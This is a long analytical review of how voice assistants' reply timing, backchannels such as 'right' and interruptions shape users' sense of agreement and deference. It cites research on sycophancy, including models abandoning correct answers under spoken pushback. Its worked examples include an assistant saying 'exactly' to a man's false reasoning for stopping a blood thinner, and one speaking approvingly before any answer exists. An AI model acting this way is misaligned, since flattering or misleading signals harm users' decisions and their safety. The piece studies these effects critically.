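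The second day's call was slow because a developer had chosen a more cautious setting for detecting the end of a turn, the servers were busy, and the caller had a poor connection. None of these causes was related to her loan. She would hear reluctance on the second day and none on the first, though the assistant was equally able to make the payment on both.

Older assistants made it hard not to hear a slow reply as reluctance. *Is It My Turn Yet?* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that assistants often waited for 700 to 1,000 milliseconds of silence before treating a turn as finished. Even their willing answers therefore came at about the point where people begin to hear unwillingness in each other. Users could learn to ignore the pause because it came every time. Gemini 4 Live answers in 390 milliseconds, well before that point, but it is no more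 inclined to agree.

A machine's delay can still carry some information. A model that reasons for longer about hard questions will take longer to answer them, so a slow reply may mean that the question was difficult. Full-duplex models might also have learned from recorded telephone calls to hesitate before a refusal. If so, the hesitation would warn callers that a refusal was coming, whether or not anything like reluctance caused it. But developers such as Ohashi and colleagues reward models for replying promptly at the end of every turn, which could train them not to hesitate.

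### Talking while another model works out the answer

An assistant can also avoid a long silence by talking before it has an answer, as GPT-Live can when it passes a question to a second model. Suppose the customer has a $5,000 bond that pays 4 per cent a year and matures in six months, and she owes $5,000 on the car at 7 per cent. Paying off the loan with the bond now would save her about $175 in loan interest over the six months, but cost her $100 in bond interest plus the penalty. She would gain $25 if the penalty is three months' interest ($50) and lose $25 if it is six months' interest ($100).

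She asks, "So I'd come out ahead?" The call might then go like this:

| Time after her question | What she hears | What the second model is doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | "Sure, so let's look at that." | Receiving the question |
| 2 seconds | "You'd be clearing the car loan, which is a nice thing to have done," | Looking up the bond's terms |
| 5 seconds | "and then you'd buy again in the spring." | Calculating the cost |
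| 8 seconds | "It actually looks like you'd lose about $25." | Finished |

For nearly eight seconds, the user hears a prompt, fluent and friendly reply, although nobody has answered her question yet. "Sure" sounds like a yes, and "nice" expresses approval of part of the plan. If she interrupts after five seconds to say "Great, do it", she will be relying on an assessment that nobody has made yet.

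A clerk who needed eight seconds to do the calculation would probably go quiet or say that he was checking. The person who asked about the cook used a silence like that to reconsider the question. The customer has no such chance, because the assistant talks through the gap. It could have started just as quickly with "Let me check the penalty", which would have correctly told her that it did not have the answer yet.

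### Experiments with slower agents

No published experiment seems to have compared how much people think a voice assistant agrees with them when it says the same "sure" after 200 milliseconds and after 900. Recent studies have used much longer delays and mostly measured things other than perceived agreement.

The study closest to a telephone call is *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025). Its 54 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and talked with nine characters, such as a shop manager and a hotel receptionist, who answered after about 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. During the delay, some characters stayed silent, some displayed a loading icon with a sound, and others touched their chin or head and said something like "Hmm, let's see...".

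When characters waited in silence before replying, participants found the slowest less competent and less engaging than the fastest, and were less willing to talk to them again. Saying "Hmm, let's see" made the 4- and 6.5-second replies seem quicker but did not significantly improve any other rating. Afterwards, 49 of the 54 participants said they had felt understood by the characters. Even the fastest replies took 1.5 seconds, so participants evidently did not treat every pause as they might have treated a friend's. However, Maslych and colleagues cite earlier research in which people could take a robot's silence of 4.5 to 5 seconds as a negative answer.

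In text, people can rate an answer more highly when it comes after a delay. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people did writing and advice tasks with GPT-4o, whose answers began to appear after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. On a 7-point scale, they rated the answers 5.76 for thoughtfulness after 2 seconds and about 6.1 after 9 or 20. They also found the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2.

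The software requested each answer immediately and held it back until the set delay had passed, so the extra wait involved no extra processing. Yet 43 of the 140 people who noticed a delay took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. The delay did not significantly change how much people trusted the information or how often they copied the model's text. Copying is only a rough measure of reliance, but these results give no sign that people who found the answers more thoughtful deferred to them more.

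Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear You in Silence*, used pauses to make a text chatbot seem a better listener. They used ten videos of counselling to identify when a counsellor answers at once, pauses briefly or leaves a long silence. Their chatbot classified each message and delayed its reply accordingly. It answered direct requests for advice without a deliberate pause, but after an emotional story it might wait several seconds while the screen showed "Assistant is reflecting quietly".

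Fifty people discussed a career problem and a relationship problem, half with this chatbot and half with one that answered as soon as it could. The pauses made the chatbot seem more human in both conversations. In the career conversation, it also scored higher for listening (5.74 versus 5.05 out of 7) and for affective trust, the feeling that it cared (5.45 versus 4.73). Neither difference was significant in the relationship conversation.

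The listening score included the same "sense of agreement" item that Cho and colleagues had used for Alexa, and again the published results do not report it separately. Cognitive trust, which included having no reservations about acting on the chatbot's advice, did not change significantly in either conversation. However, one participant, who had asked about checking a partner's phone, found the chatbot's advice against it more convincing when it took longer than usual to reply.

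The pauses may not fully explain these results. The two chatbots also had different instructions and status labels, and the one that paused sometimes told people to take a deep breath. Jiang and colleagues found that the two gave broadly similar content, but a well-placed "I see" could still have affected the results. They also cite an earlier experiment by Park and colleagues that is more directly relevant to deference. When an algorithm gave accurate advice, people trusted it more and followed it more closely if it answered slowly.

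Someone waiting for a written answer can read or think, while someone on the telephone may wonder whether the line is dead. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a nine-second pause on a call would make an assistant seem thoughtful. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, states that timing and other signals can affect what users are "willing to say or authorize", but warns against inferring more than that from the evidence. None of these three experiments measured what people would authorise.

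### Whether instant replies overstate agreement

The argument that fast replies make assistants seem to agree more strongly rests mainly on Roberts and colleagues' findings. If people hear stronger agreement in a friend's immediate "sure" than in a late one, and assistants say "sure" immediately to almost everyone, callers will hear more wholehearted agreement from an assistant than they would have from a human clerk. This seems likely for callers who are new to such assistants, but less likely for regular users, who may notice that the assistant answers everything at the same speed.

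The threshold of about 700 milliseconds also limits the effect of faster replies. An assistant that already answers in 600 milliseconds should gain little apparent agreement by answering in 300. It might still seem somewhat warmer, since Templeton and colleagues' listeners noticed differences well below the threshold.

Instant replies are less likely to make callers think the assistant has considered the matter more carefully than it has. Tan and colleagues' participants found the quickest answers the least thoughtful. A caller could hear an immediate "sure" as both willing and hasty. Noticing the haste would protect her if she wanted advice about the bond, but not if she only wanted somebody to say yes.

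Adding pauses is a poor remedy. If the assistant waited 900 milliseconds before every "sure", callers might think it had doubts about routine payments. If it waited several seconds, they might take the delay for thought, as many of Tan and colleagues' participants did, and assume the answer had been prepared more carefully than it was.

Whether such a pause is misleading depends on what the system is doing and what it tells the user. A silence while a second model checks the penalty is honest, even if the caller finds it tedious. A silence that gives an upset person time to collect herself can be useful without the system pretending to think. "Reflecting quietly" is harder to defend when the software is only waiting out a timer, as is "Hmm, let's see" when a character's answer has been ready for five seconds.

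## Whether backchannels amplify sycophancy

A voice assistant that promptly says "right" to everybody can seem to agree with them when its developers only wanted it to seem attentive. Language models also tend to agree too readily in their full answers, which researchers call sycophancy. A user might therefore hear approval throughout an explanation and again in the reply. The worry is that these small approvals make the sycophancy worse.

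### Sycophancy, politeness and warmth

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines it as a tendency to "excessively agree with, flatter, or validate users". *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several measures that researchers use, including agreement with false statements, support for what users did in personal conflicts, and failure to question how they describe a situation.

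Agreeing with a user isn't always sycophantic, since what the user said may be true, and a model can also flatter a user while contradicting them. In an earlier version of their paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who says "I think I did something wrong" and a model that replies that they did what was right for them.

Politeness, warmth and attentive listening are also distinct from sycophancy. A good pharmacist can greet a customer kindly, hear the whole story and still refuse to sell the tablets the customer wants. Kindness changes how the refusal sounds, and listening helps the pharmacist fit it to the customer's situation, but neither obliges the pharmacist to give way.

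Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar separation in a model. They instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be either mildly or strongly sycophantic. Both versions validated users in 94.3 per cent of replies to requests for advice and similar messages. But when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer to factual questions, the mild version ended on the right answer 44.7 per cent of the time and the strong version 8.7 per cent. With no special instructions, the model did so 59.6 per cent of the time.

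They also tested for sycophancy by describing each of 1,591 disputes to the model twice, once from each party's point of view, and counting how often it told both people that they were not in the wrong. Without special instructions, the model did so in 24.6 per cent of cases.

The same test works for backchannels. Suppose one caller tells the bank's assistant that the penalty is three months' interest, and another tells it six. If the assistant says "right" to both, it misleads at least one of them, whereas "mm-hm" would tell neither anything false. Saying "right" to both is sycophantic in its effect, even if it results only from a timing rule and a tendency to choose that word, and not from training to please anybody.

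### The argument in four premises

The case that backchannels amplify sycophancy has four premises:

1. People hear some listening signals as agreement.
2. Voice models produce those signals whether or not what the user says is true.
3. Approving signals lead speakers to say more of the same, or to grow surer of it.
4. A model that has said "yeah, right" is less likely to disagree afterwards.

Backchannels could mislead users even if they don't change what the model says later. They make the model itself more sycophantic only if an early "yeah, right" makes it less likely to disagree later.

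There is good evidence that some signals express agreement in conversations between people, at least a prompt "right" or "exactly" after a factual claim. "Mm-hm" rarely does. The evidence for machines is thin, since Cho and colleagues asked Alexa users about a sense of agreement but did not report the answers separately. People who talk to an assistant every day may learn that it says "right" to everything and stop paying attention to the word.

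### Approval that doesn't depend on the truth

Züfle and colleagues' system supports the second premise. It times its backchannels without regard to whether a claim is true, and "yeah" makes up about twice as large a share of its backchannels as of people's. Other developers may have trained their models differently.

Strangers on the telephone also say "right" to claims they can't check. A person who knows that a claim is false can withhold the "right", though Jefferson's recordings show that people don't always do so. A model may say "right" even when it has the relevant fact available.

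It is easier to measure whether voice models stick to the facts in their full answers. *Hearing is Believing* (Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for this, SYAUDIO, which has 4,319 multiple-choice questions about sounds, speech and music, spoken arithmetic problems, and moral scenarios. The model answers once, and then the user challenges it by rejecting the answer, asking "Are you sure?", or proposing a different answer. In another version, called mimicry, the user includes an answer in the original question.

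Yao and colleagues calculate two scores. The misleading susceptibility score is the share of initially right answers that the model changes under pressure:

MSS = right answers changed ÷ answers right at first

The correction receptiveness score is the share of initially wrong answers that it puts right:

CRS = wrong answers corrected ÷ answers wrong at first

For example, suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and the user then objects to every answer. If the model changes 12 of the right answers, its MSS is 12 ÷ 80, or 15 per cent. If it corrects 5 of the 20 wrong ones, its CRS is 25 per cent. A model that always gave in would have a high MSS, and one that never changed an answer would score zero on both.

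The results varied widely between models. When the user flatly rejected a correct answer to a hard listening question, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its answer 15.3 per cent of the time and the open model Qwen2-Audio did so 47.7 per cent of the time. On arithmetic, the rates were 1.1 and 40.5 per cent.

Yao and colleagues also compared written and spoken versions of the arithmetic and moral questions. These are the averages for three models or model families:

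| Question | User's pressure | Right answers changed | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | Written | 14.1% | 30.6% |
| Written | Spoken | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Spoken | Written | 18.5% | 19.1% |
| Spoken | Spoken | 41.5% | 22.7% |

When the whole exchange was spoken, as on a telephone call, the models abandoned right answers about three times as often as they did in writing, but they were no better at accepting valid corrections. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 3.6 per cent of its right answers in writing and 20.5 per cent in speech.

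Yao and colleagues suggest that the models retain spoken evidence less reliably and treat a spoken objection as a stronger signal. Guessing could also contribute. With four options, a model that mishears the question will still be right a quarter of the time by chance, and it has little basis for keeping that answer when challenged. When the user pushed back by naming an answer, more than 60 per cent of the changes were to that answer in 14 of 18 combinations of model and question set, so most of the changes were not random.

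SYAUDIO contains no backchannels, and its models are older than GPT-Live and Gemini 4 Live. It also stops after two rounds, whereas a real caller may press the same point for ten minutes. Its results suggest that speech can make a model more sycophantic even without backchannels, so a study that found more sycophancy in a voice assistant than in a text chatbot would not show that backchannels caused the difference.

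### "Mmm-hmm" and plural nouns

Long before voice assistants existed, psychologists tested whether an approving murmur changes what people say. The best-known experiment is Greenspoon's *The reinforcing effect of two spoken sounds* (1955), in which participants said as many words as they could in 50 minutes. The experimenter murmured "mmm-hmm" to some of them after every plural noun. According to EBSCO's reference article *Verbal Conditioning*, these participants produced more than twice as many plural nouns, while a disapproving "huh-uh" had the opposite effect.

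*Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants*, which reports two follow-up experiments, notes that Greenspoon's participants could describe neither the murmur nor the change in their own speech. Greenspoon had interviewed them only briefly and had excluded anyone who noticed the connection from the analysis, so their answers are limited evidence that a listener can steer people's talk without their knowledge.

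Later critics, including the psychologist Don Dulany, argued that people guess what the experimenter wants and then try to provide it. The guess need not be correct. A woman who hears "mmm-hmm" after "rubies" may decide to keep listing jewels, and say "diamonds" and "pearls" without thinking about plurals. If an interviewer then asks whether she noticed anything about plural nouns, she will truthfully say no.

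In *Verbal concept "Mediators" as simple operants*, William Verplanck complained that the experiments people kept repeating had mixed up at least two questions. One was which category of speech a murmur like "mm-hm" encouraged, and the other was whether its effect wore off as people got used to it. The second question matters for an assistant that may say "mm-hm" thousands of times to the same person.

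The biggest difference between Greenspoon's experiment and a voice assistant is that his "mmm-hmm" followed only plurals. An assistant's backchannels follow all kinds of statements, timed to the rhythm of the conversation. They might encourage a user to keep talking, but they can't steer the user towards a particular claim unless they favour it over others. Greenspoon's participants also had no opinion to defend, so saying more plurals did not mean believing anything more strongly.

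In a 1964 study of ordinary interviews, which are closer to a telephone call, Joseph Matarazzo and colleagues had an interviewer say "mm-hmm" while the other person was answering, and the answers became longer. *Interviewer influence on durations of interviewee speech*, a companion study by Matarazzo, Weitman and colleagues, reports that answers grew from roughly 25 seconds to 50 when the interviewer's comments went from 5 seconds to 10. Approval was therefore not the only thing that lengthened answers. Interviewees may have taken both the "mm-hmm" and the longer comments as signs of how much talk the interviewer expected.

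If a voice assistant has the same effect, callers will explain themselves at greater length. This could help the bank customer if she mentions the early-withdrawal penalty, or harm her if she talks herself further into her plan. But the effect may not carry over, since people who heard Alexa's backchannels did not talk longer than people who heard none.

### Approval and certainty

The strongest evidence that approval makes people more certain comes from research on eyewitnesses. In experiments by Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield (1998), people tried to pick a culprit from a line-up that did not include him, so every choice was wrong. Some were then told, "Good, you identified the suspect". Compared with people who heard nothing, they remembered being more certain when they chose. They also remembered having a better view of the culprit and said they had paid closer attention.

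*Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay* (Wells, Olson and Charman, 2003) repeated this with 253 mistaken witnesses to a filmed crime. Confirming feedback distorted their memories whether it came immediately or two days later. By 2003, researchers had tested more than 1,150 people, and in some conditions the effect exceeded one standard deviation, which is very large for psychology. *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* extended the research to 134 witnesses to real crimes in the United Kingdom.

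Wells and colleagues think that people don't store a record of how sure they were, but work it out from what they know now when somebody asks. Since they apparently chose the right man, they conclude that they must have seen him well. The evidence is that the feedback's effect largely disappeared when people first spent three minutes thinking privately about how confident they were and how good their view had been.

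A voice assistant's "right" is much weaker than "Good, you identified the suspect", because the bank customer hears one word while she is still explaining, whereas the witness hears a complete sentence after making a decision, from somebody who seems to know the answer. But the customer may also assume that the bank's assistant knows the bank's terms, and she may not have thought about how sure she was of the penalty. If the assistant said "exactly" after she gave her figure, that would come closest to the experiment. There is much less reason to expect a similar effect from "mm-hm".

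*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how even a perfectly logical person could become too sure. Such a person revises their beliefs whenever new evidence arrives, favouring whichever hypothesis makes that evidence most likely. But they mistakenly treat the chatbot's examples as independent evidence when the chatbot has chosen them to fit the person's hypothesis. On average, these people get no closer to the truth, but each grows more confident in their first guess.

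In a test of this, 557 people tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting with 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three had to be even. After each guess, a chatbot offered another set. If somebody guessed "increases by two", a confirming chatbot might offer 8, 10, 12, and a disconfirming one 2, 8, 14. Other participants saw random sets of even numbers, or talked to GPT-5.1 without special instructions about which sets to offer.

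| What the chatbot offered | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Sets that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1's own choice | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Sets that broke the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The confirming chatbot raised people's confidence a little, while examples that contradicted their guesses lowered it a lot. The agreeable chatbot did harm here mainly because people never saw the example that would have made them doubt. A backchannel supplies no examples, so it can't mislead people in quite the same way. But a user who hears only "right" for two minutes also misses the objection that might have changed their mind.

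### What sycophantic replies do to people

Experiments with full replies have found larger effects in personal disputes than in political discussion. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 804 people read about a conflict in which other readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that supported either the writer or those readers, and answered questions as if they were the writer. On a 7-point scale, people whose reply supported the writer rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right than the other group did, and were 1.45 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

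Another 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The effects were in the same direction but smaller, at 1.04 and 0.49 points. People rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality and trusted the chatbot more. In the experiment with written scenarios, the results held whether the reply sounded human or machine-like, so a human manner does not explain them. In the 2026 version, Cheng and colleagues report three experiments with 2,405 people, and find that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

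The non-sycophantic replies in the scenario experiment took the other side, so the difference combines the effect of support with the effect of criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* avoids this problem by using a neutral chatbot for comparison. An experiment on backchannels should likewise compare "right" with "mm-hm" or silence, because comparing it with an objection would overstate its effect.

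Naveed and Fain found a much smaller effect. In their study, 200 people discussed content moderation, a four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37 per cent of discussions, and neither this rate nor the average change in confidence differed significantly between versions. But confidence fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the version told to put accuracy above agreement, compared with 3.6 per cent for the model without special instructions. As in the number game, disagreement seems to have lowered confidence more than agreement raised it.

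The model was already fairly sycophantic without special instructions, which left little room for the sycophantic versions to do worse. Naveed and Fain also did not vary warmth separately from agreement, so their results can't show whether people responded to the warmth or the agreement. For example, people rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47, but the difference could come from tone as much as from opinions.

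*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the question about backchannels. Most of its 616 participants spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, and either side could interrupt. In some conversations, the researchers had instructed GPT-4o to hold one of the two positions. A control group only recorded their own views.

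A second AI model judged roughly nine in ten of the conversations to be sycophantic, meaning that GPT-4o reinforced the user's opinion or softened its disagreement until it posed no real challenge. People in those conversations felt that the model was more aligned with them, enjoyed the conversation more and found the model more persuasive. But sycophancy had no detectable association with how far their opinions moved. The position the model argued for did affect their opinions. When it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, people ended up 0.96 points closer to that view on an 11-point scale than the control group.

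People in a voice conversation can feel agreed with without changing their opinion. This fits the premise that signals of support create apparent agreement, and counts somewhat against the premise that they strengthen belief. But very few conversations were free of sycophancy, which makes the comparison weak, and the researchers did not assign sycophancy at random. They also asked people for their opinions but not how sure they were of them.

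Frantzi and colleagues judged whole conversations and did not vary backchannels. No published experiment seems to have varied a voice assistant's backchannels and then measured whether people thought it agreed with them, or how confident they became in a false claim. The claim that backchannels amplify the effects of sycophancy is therefore an inference from research on eyewitnesses, interviews and full-length replies.

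### Disagreeing after "yeah, right"

An early "yeah, right" could affect a model's later answer, because a full-duplex model takes its own speech into account when it predicts what comes next. People on recorded calls who have just said "right" probably don't often go on to say "no". Batista and Griffiths suggest a similar "coherence pressure" as one possible cause of sycophancy, in which a model might favour whatever continues the user's story smoothly, but they did not test it.

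SYAUDIO provides some indirect evidence. On hard listening questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered incorrectly, the model switched to the right answer 8.7 per cent of the time when the user suggested it afterwards. When the user instead included the right answer in a fresh version of the question, before the model had responded, it chose that answer 64.9 per cent of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-4o-Mini-Audio-Preview, the figures were 6.0 and 67.8 per cent.

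A model that has given an answer may thus stick to it even when the user is right. However, the two prompts also differed in wording. "It should be B" is a suggestion, while a question "about" a piano presents the piano as a fact. There was no such gap on arithmetic or moral questions. Choosing B also commits a model to much more than saying "right" as a backchannel does.

However, GPT-4o still argued with users in Frantzi and colleagues' conversations, although it used enthusiastic praise in at least 94 per cent of them. How well it disagreed depended more on which position it was told to take than on whether it had been flattering. When told to say that feminism had not gone far enough, it engaged with the reasons of 82.7 per cent of the users who disagreed, compared with only 24.5 per cent when told to say that feminism had gone too far. In the second case, it was also more likely to change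 the subject.

In tests by Dong and colleagues, the voice model that gave the most successful backchannels followed through on fewer than half of them, which gives little reason to think that a backchannel constrains what a model says next. In products like GPT-Live, a second model may also write the substance of the answer, and OpenAI has not said whether that model receives every "mhmm". On balance, the premise that backchannels constrain the model is the weakest of the four. A simple, direct test would be to insert "right" or "mm-hm" into otherwise identical conversations and count how often the model corrects the user's mistake.

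Developers could also accidentally train a model to stand by a mistaken "right" if they optimize for a benchmark that rewards consistency with its backchannels. When a user has said something false, it is better for the user if the model contradicts its earlier "right".

### Stopping a medicine early

A doctor prescribes a man a three-month course of a blood thinner for a clot in his leg. Six weeks into the course, the man explains to a voice assistant why he is going to stop taking it.

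| What he says | What he hears | Whether the claim holds up |
|---|---|---|
| "The swelling went down weeks ago," | "Yeah." | Probably, and he would know |
| "so the clot must have gone," | "Right." | No, swelling can go down first |
| "and these tablets make you bleed more easily," | "Yeah." | Yes |
| "so I'm safer without them now." | "Exactly." | No, another clot is a serious risk |

The assistant then says that he shouldn't stop without speaking to his doctor, because the risk of another clot can continue after the swelling has gone.

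The assistant's "right" and "exactly" are the problem, because they follow the two steps the man got wrong. The two "yeah"s do little harm, since they follow true statements. If he noticed only that the assistant approved of everything, he couldn't tell which responses followed his mistakes.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the user is at first 50 per cent sure that it is safe to stop, and assumes that the assistant is twice as likely to say "right" or "exactly" when he is correct as when he is wrong. Hearing both words, each of which doubles the odds, moves him from 1:1 to 4:1 in favour of stopping, or 80 per cent. He then hears the correction, which he considers ten times as likely if stopping is dangerous. The odds fall to 4:10, or about 29 per cent. Without the two approvals, the same correction would have left him at 1:10, or about 9 per cent.

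In this example the correction outweighs the assistant's "right", but he is still about three times as confident in a dangerous idea as he would have been without that approval. If the assistant says "right" just as often after false claims as after true ones, he should have given its approval no weight, but he has no easy way of knowing that.

After hearing "exactly" and then a warning, though, he might decide that the assistant had only been making listening noises, and go back to 9 per cent. Or he might conclude that it doesn't know what it is talking about, and give the warning less weight too. The calculation doesn't show which is more likely, and nobody has tested it.

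The agent could have avoided most of this by saying "mm-hm" all four times. That would have kept him talking just as well, and the warning would not have contradicted anything he had heard. He would still have had to stay on the line to hear the warning, and hearing "exactly" gives a caller good reason to hang up before then. A pharmacist would probably have interrupted at "so the clot must have gone".

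## Interruption, giving way and deference

Voice agents and users can now interrupt each other, and one side usually gives way quickly. Whoever gives way has not necessarily agreed about the facts or about what to do, though it is easy to assume so. For example, if a pharmacist interrupts a customer who is saying "so the clot must have gone", he will probably stop talking. He may still not believe her, and even if he does, he may go home and stop taking the tablets anyway.

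### Two people talking at once

People often talk at the same time without anybody minding. Schegloff (2000), in *Overlapping talk and the organization of turn-taking for conversation*, sets aside four kinds of overlap that usually aren't competitive. One person may start just as another is finishing. A listener may say "mm-hm" during a long story. Someone who can't remember a name may be glad when a friend supplies it. People also laugh, say goodbye and offer congratulations together, where waiting for a turn would be odd.

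In other overlaps, two people want the same turn, and Schegloff describes how they settle who gets it almost syllable by syllable. On the first syllable, each hears the other talking and can stop or carry on. Someone who carries on can also start to compete by speaking louder or at a higher pitch, slowing down, or cutting off a word and starting it again. The other person then has the same choice on the next syllable. The vast majority of overlaps end by the third syllable, because one person drops out either at once or as soon as the other begins to compete.

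A longer contest often means that both people need that particular turn. In one recording of a family driving to a party, the mother says she used to own about a hundred pairs of shoes. Her husband calls this a slight exaggeration, and she takes offence. He then tries to joke that she must be a centipede, which will be stale if he waits any longer. Their adult daughter is trying to soothe her mother, which also has to happen straight away. Father and daughter talk over each other until he is nearly shouting and she breaks off mid-sentence. The father wins the turn, but Schegloff doesn't think the struggle was about his status in the family, since neither remark could wait.

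Users can hear a voice agent's "mm-hm" as an interruption, even though it should be a harmless overlap. Some users of Gedeus and colleagues' avatar heard its "mhm" this way.

### Interruption and dominance

Schegloff avoids the word "interruption" in this analysis, partly because it has caused researchers so much trouble, most of which goes back to a small 1975 study of recorded casual conversations by Don Zimmerman and Candace West. They found few interruptions overall. When two people of the same sex talked, each did about half of the interrupting, but when a man and a woman talked, the man did nearly all of it. In *Women's Place in Everyday Talk*, West and Zimmerman compared these conversations with talk between parents and children and found a very similar pattern. They came to regard interruption as a way of exercising power.

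Many later studies also found that men interrupted more, but many others found no difference between the sexes, and a few found that women interrupted more. Anderson and Leaper (1998), in *Meta-Analyses of Gender Effects on Conversational Interruption*, combined 43 of these studies. Men interrupted more, but by only 0.15 standard deviations. If interruption rates in both groups follow a bell curve, a man picked at random would interrupt more than a woman picked at random about 54 per cent of the time.

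The studies also counted interruptions differently, and some included every overlap, even "uh-huh". The linguist Deborah Tannen objected that people in some communities talk along with each other to show enthusiasm, and that counting this as interruption makes them look pushy. When Anderson and Leaper looked only at intrusive interruptions, in which one person tries to take over the other's turn, the difference rose to 0.33 standard deviations, or about 59 per cent in the same comparison. It was larger in groups of three or more than in pairs, and in natural settings than in laboratories. It was also larger when the first author was a woman, so the researchers may have influenced the results.

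The broad claim that men interrupt and women give way has not held up well, though a modest difference remains for intrusive interruptions. The assumption that an interruption shows dominance has not held up well either, because so many interruptions are friendly or accidental. This limits how well a voice agent can be judged from its call logs. A log that records only when two voices overlapped would not distinguish an agent that came in slightly early, over the "please" at the end of a caller's request, from one that talked over a caller's objection.

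People may still perceive an interrupter as dominant. Anderson and Leaper cite an earlier finding that people rated successful interruptions as more domineering than unsuccessful ones, and Youngquist (2009) argues that the more someone interrupts, the more dominant they will seem. An agent that cuts in because its silence timer is too short could therefore come across as overbearing, though that doesn't mean callers would do as it suggests.

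### Three kinds of deference

Suppose the bank customer is explaining her plan when the assistant interrupts: "Sorry, the penalty is six months' interest, so I'd keep the bond." She could defer to it in three ways.

| Kind of deference | What she does | How a researcher could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Yielding the floor | Stops talking and lets it finish | How soon she stops after the overlap begins |
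| Accepting a claim | Believes the penalty is six months' interest | What she thinks the penalty is, before and after |
| Acting on advice | Keeps the bond | Whether she cashes it in |

A user can stop talking when a voice agent interrupts without believing what it says, and can believe it without following its advice. She might stop because she can't think while the agent is talking, then not believe what follows. She might believe the agent's figure and still cash in the bond because she hates owing money on the car. Or she might keep the bond, as the agent advises, without being convinced, because arguing with a telephone agent is tiring.

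A speaker who yields the floor may concede very little, as one of Schegloff's recordings shows. Kathy is explaining to a dinner guest how she wove a piece of cloth, and her husband Dave wants to point out how long it took. She says "And then each weft", finds that he is talking too, and stops. As soon as he finishes, she starts again with the same words. In Schegloff's view, she gave way briefly in order to prevail overall. The guest responds to her account of the weaving, and nobody ever takes up what Dave said.

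Losing the floor plausibly reduces people's influence over time. *Interruptions in Group Discussion* (1989) argues that people who take less part in a conversation, or dominate it less, have a harder time getting their ideas across. This may affect who makes the decisions in a family and who gets promoted at work. But people with high status may both talk more and win more arguments, so a link between the two wouldn't show that holding the floor makes people more persuasive.

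### When the agent breaks in

Two studies have mixed implications for how a machine should interrupt people. Both looked at interruptions to people's activities rather than their speech. In *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior*, Banerjee, Silva and colleagues (2018) built a mobile robot that estimated whether a person was free to be interrupted. When the robot used this estimate, people thought better of its social skills and it got more of its own work done. Participants maintained their performance on their own task despite the interruptions.

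In *Comparing Perceptions of Static and Adaptive Proactive Speech Agents*, Edwards, Doyle and colleagues (2024) tested an agent that modelled its spoken interruptions on human ones, adapting its speech to the urgency of the message and the difficulty of the task it was interrupting. They expected people to prefer it to an agent that always interrupted in the same way. Instead, people judged it a poorer dialogue partner, less consistent and less socially appropriate, and found its style of interrupting less appropriate. People may find humanlike interruptions odd from a machine, or they may prefer a machine to be predictable.

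Neither study was designed to test whether people obey a machine that interrupts them. Experiments on whether a voice agent seems domineering or gets more compliance when it interrupts appear to be rare or nonexistent. Research on human dominance can suggest what to look for, but Anderson and Leaper excluded studies of telephone conversations, so that evidence doesn't come from calls.

Current voice models are more likely to interrupt too little than too much, since the closed models Dong and colleagues tested rarely interrupted when they needed to. How much harm this does depends on what happens if the agent waits.

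If the man who plans to stop his blood thinner always stayed on the line until the agent had replied, interrupting him would gain very little, since he would hear the same warning twenty seconds later. But if one caller in twenty hangs up as soon as he has finished explaining, an agent that always interrupts would annoy twenty people and warn one who would otherwise have missed the warning. That is justified when the risk is a dangerous clot, but probably not when a caller has mixed up two hotel names, which the agent could correct after he finishes.

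Waiting is also riskier when people act while they talk. A caller who describes a repair as he does it may cut the wire before he finishes the sentence. An agent that waits for him to finish then lets him hurt himself by deferring to his turn to speak, which matters less than his safety.

### When the user breaks in

An agent can also make interruption necessary by talking too long. *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots* (2025) used this deliberately to test how its robot, Luna, handled being interrupted. Luna waited for people to state an opinion and then argued against it. Twice in each task it also talked for about a minute, once to give an introduction and disclaimers and once to tell an irrelevant story or some fun facts. Anyone who wanted to object had to wait or interrupt. A telephone agent that reads out a long summary puts callers in the same position, and a caller who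 stays silent throughout hasn't necessarily agreed to any of it.

Most people who interrupt a voice agent would probably expect it to stop and to take account of what they said. It is much easier to hear whether the agent has stopped than whether it has taken the interruption into account. In *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5*, Lin, Kuan and colleagues (2025) tested five agents on interruptions, backchannels, side conversations and background speech. One of the two main strategies they found was to yield quickly and deal with the disruption first. An agent that does this seems very accommodating, but its next reply may show that it did not take account of what the user said.

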